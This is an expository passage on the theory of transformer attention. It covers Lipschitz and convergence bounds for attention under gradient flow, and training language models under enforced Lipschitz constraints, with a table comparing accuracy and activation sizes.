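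The exponential dependence on the radius comes from measuring the change in a set of tokens by an average distance. Moving a tiny share of the tokens very far changes this distance little, but softmax can give those few tokens nearly all the weight. Barboni and colleagues instead follow the map Λ that sends each initial token to its position at a given depth, and they measure a change in Λ by the largest displacement of any token. If no token moves by more than ε and all have length at most R, each score changes by at most ε·R times a factor that depends on the sizes of Q and q. The weighted average of the tokens then changes by an amount of order ε·R². The Lipschitz constant therefore grows quadratically with R and does not depend on the number of tokens.

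A quadratic bound on the growth of the Lipschitz constant does not rule out blow-up in the forward pass, as dh/dt = h² shows. Attention avoids blow-up because its output is V times an average of tokens, so the output's length is at most ‖V‖ times that of the longest token. This bound grows only linearly with token length. Over the full depth, the length of the longest token grows by at most a factor of e^v, where v is the average of ‖V‖ over heads and layers. If v = 1, no token becomes more than about 2.7 times as long as the longest one at the start.

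Training also needs a bound on V. The gradient with respect to Q and q contains V, so a change in the rest of the network could have an unlimited effect on heads with very large V. Barboni and colleagues first pass V through a smooth bounded function, which has the same role as a bounded σ in the mean-field limit of one hidden layer. Grönwall's inequality then shows that two gradient flows from the same start coincide. Barboni and colleagues extend this result to ordinary attention if all the matrices V start within a fixed bound. This is plausible because the speed at which V changes does not depend on V's size, so V can leave the bound only gradually.

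The energy argument also applies here. The loss falls at least as fast as the squared speed of the distribution of heads, so by time t that distribution has moved at most √(t·ℒ(0)) in the distance that Barboni and colleagues use.

Their convergence theorem is much more restrictive. It requires a starting loss below

C·λ₀³/n³,

where n is the number of training examples, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix at the start, averaged over depth, and C depends on the size of the starting weights. With C = λ₀ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the loss must already be below 10⁻⁹. The cubes come from two distances. The eigenvalue stays positive while the weights move less than about λ₀/n, and a flow with a Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant of order λ₀/n moves a distance of order √(ℒ(0)·n/λ₀). The second distance is smaller than the first only if ℒ(0) is below λ₀³/n³, up to constants. Training then stays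 near its start and reaches zero loss exponentially fast.

With suitable starting weights, λ₀ is positive for almost all finite sets of tokens drawn from a continuous distribution, but not when every example consists of a single token. The attention average is then that token, whatever the scores, so Q and q have no effect. The theorem also does not cover the causal masks of language models, which stop a token from attending to later ones.

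### Training under an enforced Lipschitz limit

Instead of proving that the weights stay bounded, one can constrain them during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, where they trained language models with a known Lipschitz bound at every step. The bound limits how much the output can change when the input changes. The effect of changing the weights is closely related, because a change in one layer's weights reaches the output through all the later layers.

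They made every component Lipschitz. They divided GELU by 1.1289, its largest slope, and removed the usual normalization layers. They also divided the attention scores by the vector length d instead of √d. Two vectors of length d with entries of size 1 have a dot product of d if they align perfectly, so only division by d keeps the score at 1. With L layers, each one outputs

(1 − 1/L)·x + (1/L)·block(x),

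which has Lipschitz constant 1 if the block does.

They also capped the norms of the weight matrices after every step. The optimizer Muon suits this because the norm of its update never exceeds the step size. With Muon, weight decay therefore strictly guarantees bounded weights, which it does not do with AdamW.

The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

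| Model | Cap on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Lipschitz components | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Lipschitz components | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Lipschitz components | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Lipschitz components | none | none | 0.7 billion | diverged | – |

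Keeping the Lipschitz bound small enough to be informative reduces accuracy by almost half. Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. The bound grows this large because the limit on the activations compounds from layer to layer once matrix norms may exceed 1, and the Lipschitz constant of each attention layer depends on that limit.

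The caps still seem useful, since the same architecture diverged without them. The largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, nearly a thousand times smaller than in the standard model, so the network operates far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues have not tested whether this stability persists in larger models.

Limiting the Lipschitz bound hurt performance much less on small problems. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger baseline. The baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619 and lost accuracy more slowly when an attacker altered the images.

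*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) also found a benefit from a Lipschitz constraint. An optimizer designed around one improved how well language models learned "impossible" languages, artificial ones that break the patterns of human language. This task is narrow, and the result does not show that the constraint would help in general training, where the results of Newhouse and colleagues suggest it does not.
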